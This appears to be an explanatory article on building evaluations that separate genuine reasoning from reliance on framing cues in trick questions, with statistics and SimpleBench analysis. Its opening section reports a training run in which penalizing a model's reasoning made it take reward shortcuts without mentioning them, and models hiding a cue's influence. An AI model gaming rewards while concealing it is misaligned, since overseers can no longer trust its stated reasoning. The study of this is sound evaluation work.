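Reasoning models may describe cues more often than ordinary models because of how developers train them. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. Developers of ordinary models have often rewarded whole replies that a rating model scores highly. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a rater, it strongly preferred replies that hid a cue's influence to replies that admitted it. A reply that openly defers to a professor, for example, looks less competent than one that gives a confident but false explanation.

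Penalizing a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task as intended, can make the model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

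Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them without mentioning them. If the total rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them without mentioning them. An evaluator who only read the traces could have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions. The first run was small, Google did not use it for any released model, and these shortcuts aren't framing cues. But the same kind of penalty could remove mentions of framing cues too.

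Some newer models may also write out less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

### Looking at internal states instead

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its written reasoning. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two ways of framing a multiple-choice question produce different internal states. One prompt asked for the correct option and the other asked for the incorrect ones. Both used the same question, options and answer key, so a consistent model should get the same items right with either prompt.

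The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B. They added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt so they could read the model's state after it had processed everything else. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, the states for the two framings separated clearly. The researchers then copied the state from a run with one framing into a run with the other and let the model answer.

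The swap raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. Answers also became more consistent across framings. Of the MMLU questions that GLM-4 got right under at least one framing, it got 78% right under both, up from 73%. Replacing the state with zeros or random values disrupted the replies much more, so the effect depended on what the state contained.

This is evidence that a question's framing affects a model's internal processing in ways that influence its answer. It doesn't show that either framing made the model skip the reasoning. Different internal states are unsurprising, because asking for the wrong options is a different task from asking for the right one, even if the answer key is the same. The method was also fragile, since moving the added token to other tested positions made more than 95% of replies incoherent or unusable.

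### Testing what a trace suggests

A reasoning trace is most useful for suggesting which cue to test. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine and wrote in its trace that the other things belong in a kitchen. *Test-Time Reasoners* then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen. This time, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

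The trace suggested a cue, and changing the options confirmed that the answer depended on it. This is only one item, and the researchers would have to repeat the change with the question visible to learn whether Gemini still relies on the cue.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a fault. When o1 applied the old chameleon proof to a puzzle it didn't fit, the error was visible in the text, whatever its cause. A correct derivation is harder to interpret. It shows that the model can produce a valid argument, but the model might have chosen the answer from a cue and filled in the argument afterwards. Even if a model does the napkin-ring integral correctly, an evaluator would still need to test it on a changed problem, such as the one with the flat-bottomed drill.

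## How to build an evaluation that controls for cues

Changing the detail that should decide the answer, as the flat-bottomed drill does in the napkin ring problem, tests whether a model's answer depends on that detail. But the answer to a single changed problem could still come from luck, memory or cues in the answer options. An evaluator can control for most of these by combining methods from the experiments described above.

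| Step | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a trick question and a matched twin | Models that always expect a trick | Cues that the edit itself adds |
| 2. Have people answer both | Versions with no clear answer | Readings that occur only to models |
| 3. Pose each version as a puzzle and as a sincere request | Effects of the label | Cues present under both labels |
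| 4. Collect an answer before showing any options | Cues in the options | Cues in the question |
| 5. Ask each version many times | Lucky answers | Consistent use of a cue |
| 6. Grade each version by its own key | Graders that expect the trick everywhere | Mistakes in the keys |
| 7. Try to predict the answers with the question hidden | Cues that the audit can find | Cues that a stronger model could find |

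### Writing and framing a pair

Suppose an evaluator writes this trick question: "It's pouring with rain, and the bike shop is just across the road. I'm going there to have a new saddle fitted. Should I take my bike or leave it at home?"

Suppose a question asks whether to take your bike to a nearby shop in the rain to have a new saddle fitted. The right answer is to take it, because the shop can't fit the saddle without the bike, even though the rain and the short distance are reasons to leave it at home. A paired question replaces "saddle" with "helmet", so the better answer is to leave the bike at home. A model that always treats such questions as tricks will get the saddle question right and the helmet question wrong.

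Changing one word keeps the two versions similar in length and style, but it also adds a cue, because a model could associate "saddle" with taking the bike without considering where the bike has to be. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by writing questions in sets of four. Each question asks whether using a certain tool is wise. One set pairs each of two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, with each of two rooms, one very dry and one dangerously wet. Each tool is right for one room and wrong for the other, so neither the tool nor the room alone determines the answer. For the bike shop, the evaluator could add a question about returning a saddle, which doesn't require bringing the bike.

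Different people should then answer each version, because anyone who sees both will notice the changed word. If the question had ended "Should I walk or take my bike?", some people would have pointed out that you can do both by pushing the bike. Li and colleagues made such problems easier to spot by letting raters answer "both", "depends" or "neither". They also required an average confidence of at least 3.5 out of 5.

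Next, the evaluator puts two openings of similar length before each version, such as "Here's a riddle for you" and "I'm just about to leave". This makes four prompts, but the opening doesn't change the correct answer. Suppose that over many such pairs, a model gives the trick answer at these rates:

| | Trick questions | Ordinary twins | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere request | 60% | 20% | 0.40 |
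| Labelled puzzle | 80% | 40% | 0.40 |

The label raised the model's accuracy on the trick questions by 20 points, but it raised the rate of trick answers on their ordinary twins just as much. It therefore only made the model more likely to give a trick answer, whether or not the question was a trick. If the rate on the ordinary twins had stayed at 20%, selectivity would have risen to 0.60, which would suggest that the label made the model check the questions more carefully.

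The task in a prompt can affect a model's answer as much as a label can. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested models on engineering problems, some of which described impossible designs, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load. When the prompt asked for a full set of calculations, Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams. When asked only whether each of 80 new beams and spinning disks was feasible, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. It accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for full calculations. A score therefore describes how a model performs with a particular prompt, so the evaluator should publish the prompt's exact wording.

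### Collecting and grading the answers

The bike question names both possible answers, and each is correct for one version, so the choices don't reveal which answer is right. Four written options may reveal more. One precaution is to have the model reason before it sees the options, though reasoning models may start reasoning again once the options appear. When Raman and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above" at that stage, most models did worse, and the loss was 2 to 15 points when the replaced option was the correct answer.

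A safer test leaves out the options and has another model compare each free-form answer with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tried this on difficult competition problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it had the reference answer, while a much larger model without it reached 0.72. Multiple-choice testing reached only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it had failed to solve without seeing the options.

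The reference answer must match the version of the question the model saw. A grader told that the bike has to be at the shop would probably reject "leave it at home" when the question is about the helmet, much as Li and colleagues' judge rejected 95 of 96 correct answers.

A model can fail a trick question because it missed the trick or because it lacked the skill to solve the problem. To separate the two, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) counts a failure on a trick question only if the same model solved the original problem without the trick. It calls the resulting failure rate the trap gap.

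Ten replies to each of the four bike prompts, or 40 per model, show how consistently a model answers this pair but not how it would do on other pairs. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that treating repeated replies as independent makes results look more precise than they are. If selectivity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, the standard error with 100 pairs is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, a margin of about 10 points either way. Counting ten repetitions of each pair as 1,000 separate pairs would wrongly shrink the margin to about 3 points.

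To compare two models on the same pairs, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each pair and average the differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of that average as

SE = √(Var(difference)/n),

where n would here be the number of pairs. This is smaller than the error from treating the two sets of scores as unrelated, provided that the models tend to find the same items hard. Few benchmarks report anything of the kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 of them and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

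The last step is to check for cues that reveal the answers without the reasoning. A model that sees only the options "take it" and "leave it", without the question, should average 50% over each pair, whichever option it prefers. A clear departure from 50% would suggest a mistake in the setup, such as listing the correct option first too often.

A test that hides the question can't detect cues in the question's wording, so the evaluator should also train a simple classifier to predict the answers from the words alone. Dong and colleagues did this with their tool questions, and the classifier did no better than chance on situations with tools it had not seen.

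A test that finds no cues may simply have been too weak to detect them. Researchers removed many of HellaSwag's guessable items to create GoldenSwag, and models that saw only the options did worse on it. But when Chandak and colleagues repeated their TruthfulQA test on GoldenSwag, their small model scored 93%, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag. Deleting suspicious items, as Ovcharov did with the judges' exam and Namjoo and colleagues did with TruthfulQA, can also leave cues that a stronger test would find.

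### How the mix of questions decides the winner

The share of trick questions in a test can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A gives the trick answer to 95% of trick questions, where it is right, and to 85% of ordinary questions, where it is wrong. Model B gives it to 85% of trick questions and 15% of ordinary ones. A scores higher on trick questions, 95% to 85%, but B scores higher on ordinary questions, 85% to 15%.

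If trick questions make up a share q of the test, the overall scores are

A = 0.95q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.80q

B = 0.85q + 0.85(1 − q) = 0.85.

The models tie when q = 0.875, so A scores higher than B only if more than seven in eight questions are tricks. If half the questions are tricks, A scores 55% and B scores 85%.

In Yang and Wang's results, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, so they would have tied on a test containing only those beams. But Luna also rejected 18 of the 38 possible beams and disks, while Sol rejected none of them.

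An even mix of trick and ordinary questions gives no advantage to a model that always expects a trick, or to one that never does. But tricks are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so the score on an even mix doesn't predict how a model will do there. If tricks made up about 13% of questions, the rate at which Wang and colleagues found false premises in real questions, A would score only about 25%. If an evaluator publishes the rates for trick and ordinary questions separately, readers can work out the score for whatever mix they expect.

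### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

A model's accuracy depends on how well it distinguishes trick questions from ordinary ones and on how readily it suspects a trick. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these separately. It assumes that each question gives the model some evidence of a trick, and that the model gives the trick answer when the amount of evidence passes a threshold. It also assumes that these amounts form one bell curve for trick questions and another, with a lower average, for ordinary ones.

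The *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A hit is a trick answer to a trick question, and a false alarm is a trick answer to an ordinary one. From the rates of each,

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

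The function z converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the area lies to the left of the centre. Similarly, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(15%) is −1.04.

Model A has a sensitivity of 1.64 − 1.04, or about 0.6, and a criterion of −1.34. The negative criterion means that it treats questions as tricks on little evidence. Model B has a sensitivity of 1.04 + 1.04, or about 2.1, and a criterion of 0, so it has no bias toward either response.

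Selectivity is easier to understand than d′, but it depends more on the model's overall tendency to give the trick answer. If model B kept its sensitivity but became as biased toward the trick answer as model A, it would give that answer to 99% of trick questions and 62% of ordinary ones. Its selectivity would fall from 0.70 to 0.37, even though it could still tell the two kinds apart equally well.

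In the invented framing results above, d′ is about 1.1 with either opening. The puzzle label moves only the criterion, from +0.29 to −0.29. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. In 14 comparisons, changes meant to bias the models' answers shifted the criterion every time but changed d′ reliably in only three. The order of the answer options also moved the criterion, by 0.78 on average, so a measured criterion reflects the prompt as well as the model.

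The same formulas can describe the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues if inventive readings count as trick answers. The models had a d′ of about 0.9 and a criterion of −0.5, while people had a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of +0.4. This suggests that people were better at telling the riddles apart and more reluctant to see a trick, whereas the models were too eager to see one. The figures are rough because they combine different models, people and riddles.

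There are several problems with applying the theory to language models:

- The criterion depends on which questions are in the test. If the ordinary questions look more like tricks, the midpoint moves, so Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria from different benchmarks.
- A model may prefer a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their yes-or-no questions and found that, for four of 16 models, an apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for answering "no".
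- The two bell curves may not be equally wide, as the formulas assume. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, estimated the ratio of their widths for three models answering factual questions and found values between 0.52 and 0.84, where 1 would mean equal widths. In that case, a change in the criterion can look like a change in sensitivity.
- A perfect score has no finite z. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden condition in Li and colleagues' test, so an evaluator would have to adjust its score slightly, for example by adding half an error, before calculating d′.

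### Testing for consistency with families of questions

Asking variants of the same question can also show whether a model is reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four prompts. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout but keep the logic of the task.

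Each model answered every prompt six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four replies drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four replies from c. Multiplying this value across the four prompts gives the family score, which is the chance that 16 replies, four for each prompt, are all correct.

This is a strict standard. A model that answers three prompts correctly on every try and the fourth on five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 23/24, or 96%, but a family score of only 5/15, or 33%.

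The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their family scores averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on family scores.

Family scoring detects weaknesses that a single wording would often miss. When one of the top twelve models made any mistake in a family, the mistakes were confined to one of the four prompts in 61% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. An evaluator who picked one prompt at random from such a family would have missed the problem three times out of four. Repeating each prompt also matters, because about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

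But the variants all keep the trick, so a cue that all four share can still help a model. If every prompt in a family were a trick question, a model that always gave the trick answer would get a perfect family score. Model A's undeserved lead would also grow. Assuming independent errors, it would have a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of getting all 16 replies right, compared with 7% (0.85¹⁶) for model B. If two of the four prompts were ordinary twins, A's score would fall almost to zero and B's would stay at 7%.

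Over-application appears in the benchmark. Kelly and colleagues had another model classify the wrong answers. In about 8% of them, the tested model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. But the family score doesn't separate these errors from other mistakes, such as miscounting mugs. Adding matched twins to the families would let the benchmark measure selectivity as well as consistency.

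### What the controls cost

Careful checking eliminates many questions. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 complete question families and dropped 64 because too few people could answer the original question. They removed another 115 after an audit for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers and variants that changed the task. They had tested only the original questions on people, so they relied on the audit to check the variants. Li and colleagues needed at least 2,820 human judgments to produce their 100 scenarios.

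Removing the trick from a question can leave a twin with more than one defensible answer. The evaluator can discard the twin, accept several answers, as Fascendini and colleagues did, or add a detail that leaves only one answer but may also give away the trick. Technical problems can be ambiguous too. Yang and Wang's original beam problems didn't specify which of two joined sections determined the beam's strength at a support. If the stronger section did, 14 of the 20 supposedly impossible beams were possible. When the researchers stated the correct rule, Claude Opus 5 still rejected only four of the 20, so ambiguity explained only some of its failures.

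Small edits can also introduce cues. The simplest way to make a beam problem impossible is to increase the load, but then a model may be able to identify the impossible problems by their large numbers. In 30 pairs of problems from Yang and Wang's earlier study, the stated load or speed alone separated impossible problems from possible ones with an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. For the new study, they set each load or speed relative to that design's limit, and the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.57. To do this, they generated the possible and impossible problems separately, so the new set has no matched pairs.

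Published questions can end up in a model's training data. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the rest private, which protects the private ones but prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Matched pairs give some protection even after publication, because a model that has memorised only the saddle question may wrongly recommend taking the bike for the helmet too.

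The environmental study similarly checks whether a model's wrong answer to a variant is the correct answer to the original question. It reports a leak only when at least two models make this error and also answer the original correctly. A model that had memorised the answers to both versions would pass this check, so the evaluator needs to keep writing new pairs.

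## What a score on trick questions says about reasoning

Few published benchmarks use all of these controls. SimpleBench, a well-known test that includes trick questions, publishes one score per model and no scores on matched ordinary questions. Its best score more than doubled in two years, which shows that models give the expected answer more often but not how they arrive at it.

### The rise in SimpleBench scores

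SimpleBench's questions cover space, time and social situations, and need no specialist knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times.

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people averaged 83.7% on the benchmark. All 13 models in the original 2024 comparison did worse, including OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 79.6% in February 2026, and Mikhail Doroshenko recorded Anthropic's Claude Fable overtaking it in June with 81.9%. SimpleBench's introduction still lists 81.9% as the record, but Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reproduces higher scores from the 8 September leaderboard, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

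The two leading models may not be better than people at these questions, since the human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, that score's margin of error would be about five points either way, and it is probably wider because some people are better at such questions than others. The 45-point rise in model scores since o1-preview is much too large to be noise.

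SimpleBench lists an early score of 10.7% for GPT-4o mini, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six options. If the model had merely failed to understand the questions, it should have scored close to chance, so something about the wrong options probably made it more likely to choose them.

### Cues in two published questions

Ten of the questions are public. Sane and McLean (2024), in *A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench*, discuss one in which Agatha stacks five ham sandwiches in Room A. She tapes the top surface of the uppermost sandwich to her walking stick and walks to Room B. The question is how many whole sandwiches are now in each room, and the options are, in shortened form:

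- A. Four in Room A and none in Room B
- B. None anywhere
- C. Four in Room B and one in Room A
- D. All five in Room B
- E. Four in Room B and one in Room A
- F. All five in Room A

The answer is A, presumably because the tape lifts only the top slice of bread. A hasty reader would expect the whole top sandwich to come away, leaving four in Room A and one in Room B. No option matches this, so that reader will probably choose A as the closest and get the question right without noticing the trick. Options C and E are identical, so neither can be the only correct answer.

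In another question, Peter needs CPR, and the only person around is his best friend Paul, who once insulted Peter's expensive Pokémon collection. The options for how Paul will respond include "probably not", "half-heartedly" and "pretend to". The correct one, "definitely", is the only option in which he simply helps. Picking the odd one out worked very well on TruthfulQA, and it also works here.

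Two examples don't show how common such cues are in the other questions, but the benchmark's author seems to share the concern. Video Highlight's *Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Downfall of Benchmarks*, a summary of one of his videos, includes the point that models might recognise trick questions from their answer options.

### What could explain the rise

Better reasoning and several kinds of cue use would each raise the scores. The table shows how an evaluator could tell them apart by testing older and newer models on altered versions of the questions.

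| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Add a matched twin without the trick to each question | Newer models do better on both versions |
| A learned expectation of tricks | Use the same twins | Newer models give the trick answer more often on the twins too |
| Cues in the options | Hide the question, or withhold the options | Newer models gain most when they can see the options |
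| Familiarity with this kind of puzzle | Put the same hidden facts into ordinary requests for advice | Newer models improve less on the requests than on the puzzles |

More than one of these explanations may be true. Memorising the public questions can't explain much, because they are only ten of the 213 and could add at most about five percentage points to a model's score. Those ten could still teach a model what SimpleBench questions are like.

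Experiments with prompts have not settled the matter. The standard prompt tells the model that it is an expert who will "always pick the most realistic answer". It doesn't mention tricks, but "realistic" may steer a model away from treating the sandwich question as arithmetic. SimpleBench also tried a prompt designed for the benchmark on some of the models and reports "slight improvements". If that prompt warned of tricks, the small gain would suggest that a warning alone doesn't help much, but SimpleBench's summary of the results doesn't give the wording.

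In January 2025, the benchmark's author announced a contest to find better prompts for 20 SimpleBench questions. In the video *OpenAI Backtracks, Gunning for Superintelligence*, he invited entrants to test whether telling a model "it's a trick question" would help. A higher score would not have shown that the model reasoned better, because the questions had no matching versions without the trick.

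Sane and McLean's own experiment has the same limitation. They prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to reason one step at a time, check each step and start again if they found a bad assumption. With these prompts, the two models scored about as well on the ten public questions as their successors, o1-preview and Claude 3.5. But the prompts also told the models to consider real-world factors that might affect the solution. This hints at where the tricks lie, so the gain could have come from the checking or from the hint.

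### Is using a cue a kind of reasoning?

Suppose that cues do account for part of the rise. Whether this counts against the models is disputed.

One view is that working out why someone is asking a question is part of understanding it. Grice's stranded driver would be worse off if he took the remark about the garage only as a fact about the area. If most questions that mention an irrelevant quarrel over Pokémon are tricks, the quarrel is evidence about the answer. People make such inferences too, and can get test questions wrong as a result. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* reports that people and weaker models both had particular difficulty with questions that invited a reasonable inference beyond the literal meaning. It attributes this to a sensitivity that people and models share, rather than to a defect specific to models.

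This is a good defence of the behaviour, but it doesn't show what the score measures. A model might recognise that the sandwich question is a trick without understanding what the tape does. It would deserve credit for inferring the question writer's intentions, but its score would be a misleading measure of reasoning about physical objects.

People concerned with a test's *construct validity* ask whether it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For them, a high score doesn't show that a model has done the intended reasoning if it can get the answers another way, however crude or ingenious. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) builds partial-input tests into software for checking benchmarks. Of the benchmarks it compares, only Winogrande held up. Each Winogrande answer is a single word, which leaves little room for cues.

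The validity requirement is more workable if it allows methods other than reasoning to explain only a small part of the score. Taken literally, it would rule out every multiple-choice test, since a model can always guess.

This leads to a third view, that shortcuts exist but explain little of how models answer complete questions. The best evidence for it is that models kept nearly the same ranking on Balepur and Rudinger's 820-question contrast set, where the options alone could not give the answer. The Spanish medical exam also supports this view, because the best model scored far higher than it would have by always picking the longest option.

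But this evidence is about cues in the options of ordinary questions. In trick questions, the cue may be the form of the question itself, and the size of its effect varies widely. In Li and colleagues' matched pairs, accuracy on the trick questions alone was 4 to 11 points higher than balanced accuracy. If SimpleBench scores were inflated by that much, most of the 45-point rise would remain. In the riddle experiment, however, the models' average accuracy fell by 34 points when the trick was removed, and an effect that large could account for much of the rise. The smaller figure may be the better guide because SimpleBench questions are more original than riddles copied from the internet, but only a test with matched pairs would show this.

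### Where the disagreement lies

Part of the dispute is about the word "reasoning". In a broad sense, it means any sensible inference from evidence, including evidence about the person who wrote the question. In a narrower sense, it means working out the answer from the situation the question describes. Don's solution to the napkin-ring problem was reasoning in the broad sense, but it skipped the geometry the puzzle was about. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether he reasoned, so it is more useful to name the specific ability a score is supposed to measure.

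The other part is a question of fact, namely whether the cue will be there when someone uses the model. Let s be the share of questions that a model works out, and let c be its success rate on the rest. Its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)c.

Suppose one model works out the answers to 84% of SimpleBench questions and guesses at random among six options on the rest. It scores 0.84 + 0.16 × 1/6, or about 87%. Suppose another model works out only 60% but uses cues to get two thirds of the rest right. It scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 2/3, also about 87%. On equally difficult questions without cues, the first model still scores about 87%, while the second has to guess on the other 40% and drops to about 67%. If the cues pointed to wrong answers, the second model would score 60%.

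In an app for solving riddles, a model that follows framing cues would be as useful as one that reasons, because the developer can expect the cues to be present. People who want advice about errands can't expect this, since few people who ask for directions to a car wash are setting a puzzle. It is rational to follow a reliable cue, but framing cues are reliable only where tricks are common.

### Judging the steps instead of the answer

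If the same answer can come from different processes, an evaluator could try to score the process. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue for this in a guide for researchers. They define reasoning as a search for a connection between what a question gives and what it asks for, through a chain of intermediate ideas. In their notation, a solver starts from the question x and moves through states

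s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

stopping at the first state that meets the goal. Having several steps is not enough for a process to count as a search. The solver must also choose each step, and decide when to stop, in light of what it has found so far.

The guide contrasts this with two easier ways to get the right answer. *Memorisation* is near-exact recall of text. *Comprehension*, as the guide uses the word, is association between words and ideas that still holds when the text is rephrased. In one of the guide's examples, the question is where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to find the answer, "populated areas".

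Nwadike and colleagues also give a technical reason for looking at written steps. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't do a search of unlimited length in one go. Writing down intermediate results lets it continue for as long as the problem requires. This matters for long searches, but many trick questions need only two or three steps, so a model might well work through one without writing anything.

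They propose three levels of evidence. Level 0 is a report of final answers alone, such as SimpleBench's leaderboard. At Level 1, researchers publish the model's written reasoning without checking it. At Level 2, they check every step, ideally with a program, and report two figures. The *step validity rate* is the share of steps that are correct, averaged over problems, and the *verified solution rate* is the share of problems in which every step is correct. For two ten-step solutions, one entirely correct and the other with a single wrong step, the step validity rate is 95% and the verified solution rate is 50%.

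A model's written steps may be correct and still have nothing to do with how it chose its answer. The guide discusses this objection at length and recommends that researchers measure the connection and try to strengthen it instead of giving up on written reasoning. It suggests altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

This test can give a misleading result when the answer implied by the edited step isn't among the options. Suppose a model writes that only the top slice of bread sticks to Agatha's stick, and an evaluator changes this to the whole top sandwich. The answer should then be four sandwiches in one room and one in the other, but SimpleBench doesn't offer that option. The model may therefore stay with A, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the step had no influence.

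Some cue use passes the guide's own tests. A model can eliminate C and E because they are identical, then reject other options one at a time until one is left. Each step depends on the last, and each may be valid if the question has exactly one correct answer. This is a search in the guide's sense, although the model has reasoned more about the options than about sandwiches. To exclude it, the evaluator has to decide in advance which premises a solution may use, which raises the same disagreement over the word "reasoning".

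The guide's efficiency measure could reward the use of cues. It averages a model's accuracy over several limits on the length of its reasoning, so a model scores higher if it reaches the right answer sooner. Suppose the limits are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. A model that recognises the type of puzzle and answers at once might score 85% at every limit, for an average of 85%. A model that works the problems out might score 20%, 60% and 85%, for an average of 55%. The measure is useful for studying when models stop reasoning, but a test full of cues needs matched twins just as much with this measure as with ordinary accuracy.

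### Why wrong answers are weak evidence of inability

Neither high nor low scores on trick questions prove whether a model can reason, though critics sometimes cite failures as proof that models can't. Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A model that follows a misleading cue has performed badly, but it may have had the competence to solve the problem.

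In one example from the video about the prompt contest, Hussain is looking at a laptop that shows a randomly changing letter, which he can enlarge by remote control. He can't tell W from M. The question is how likely he is to identify the letter from a couple of football-field lengths away. OpenAI's o1 Pro answered 96%, which is correct if he can see the screen, since he would recognise 24 of the 26 letters and guess right half the time on the other two, for a total of 25/26. The official answer is 1/26, because he can only guess from that distance.

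The model therefore did the calculation suggested by the detail about W and M, and did it correctly, but without allowing for the distance. The official answer is debatable, though. At two football fields, or about 183 metres, a person with standard eyesight can read a letter about 27 centimetres tall, and a laptop screen is roughly 20 centimetres high. Hussain would only just fail to read the letter and could probably guess it correctly more than one time in 26. A solver who expects a trick gets this question right more easily than one who works out the optics. However, the video's presenter says that o1 Pro gives the same answer at ten football fields, where a letter would have to be more than a metre tall to be readable, so the model does seem to have neglected the distance.

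A wrong answer to a trick question can be weak evidence that a model is unable to solve the underlying problem. Suppose a model that can solve the problem still gets it wrong 90% of the time because of a misleading cue, and a model that can't solve it gets it wrong 95% of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a wrong answer lowers the probability that the model can solve the problem only from 50% to 90/(90 + 95), or about 49%. An error on a version without the cue would be much more informative, because a capable model would seldom make it.

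Several experiments have found that models can make such errors despite having the relevant ability. In the study by Malek and colleagues, for example, models did better when the same easy puzzle had a new story. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* reports that Llama 2 70B, an older model, was almost perfectly accurate when researchers measured the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Some reasoning models also came closer to ideal judgements about grammar when prompted to respond as expert linguists.

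Without this kind of evidence, a claim of hidden competence could excuse any failure. But GPT-4o solved only about half of Malek and colleagues' puzzles even with a new story, so resemblance to the famous originals can't explain all its mistakes. And a model's ability to give better advice under another prompt doesn't help a person who follows its bad advice.

An evaluator could separately ask o1 Pro whether anyone can read a laptop screen from ten football fields away. If it answered no, it would have had the knowledge and failed to apply it. If it answered yes, it would have lacked a fact about eyesight, and its error on the trick question would still not show that it couldn't reason.
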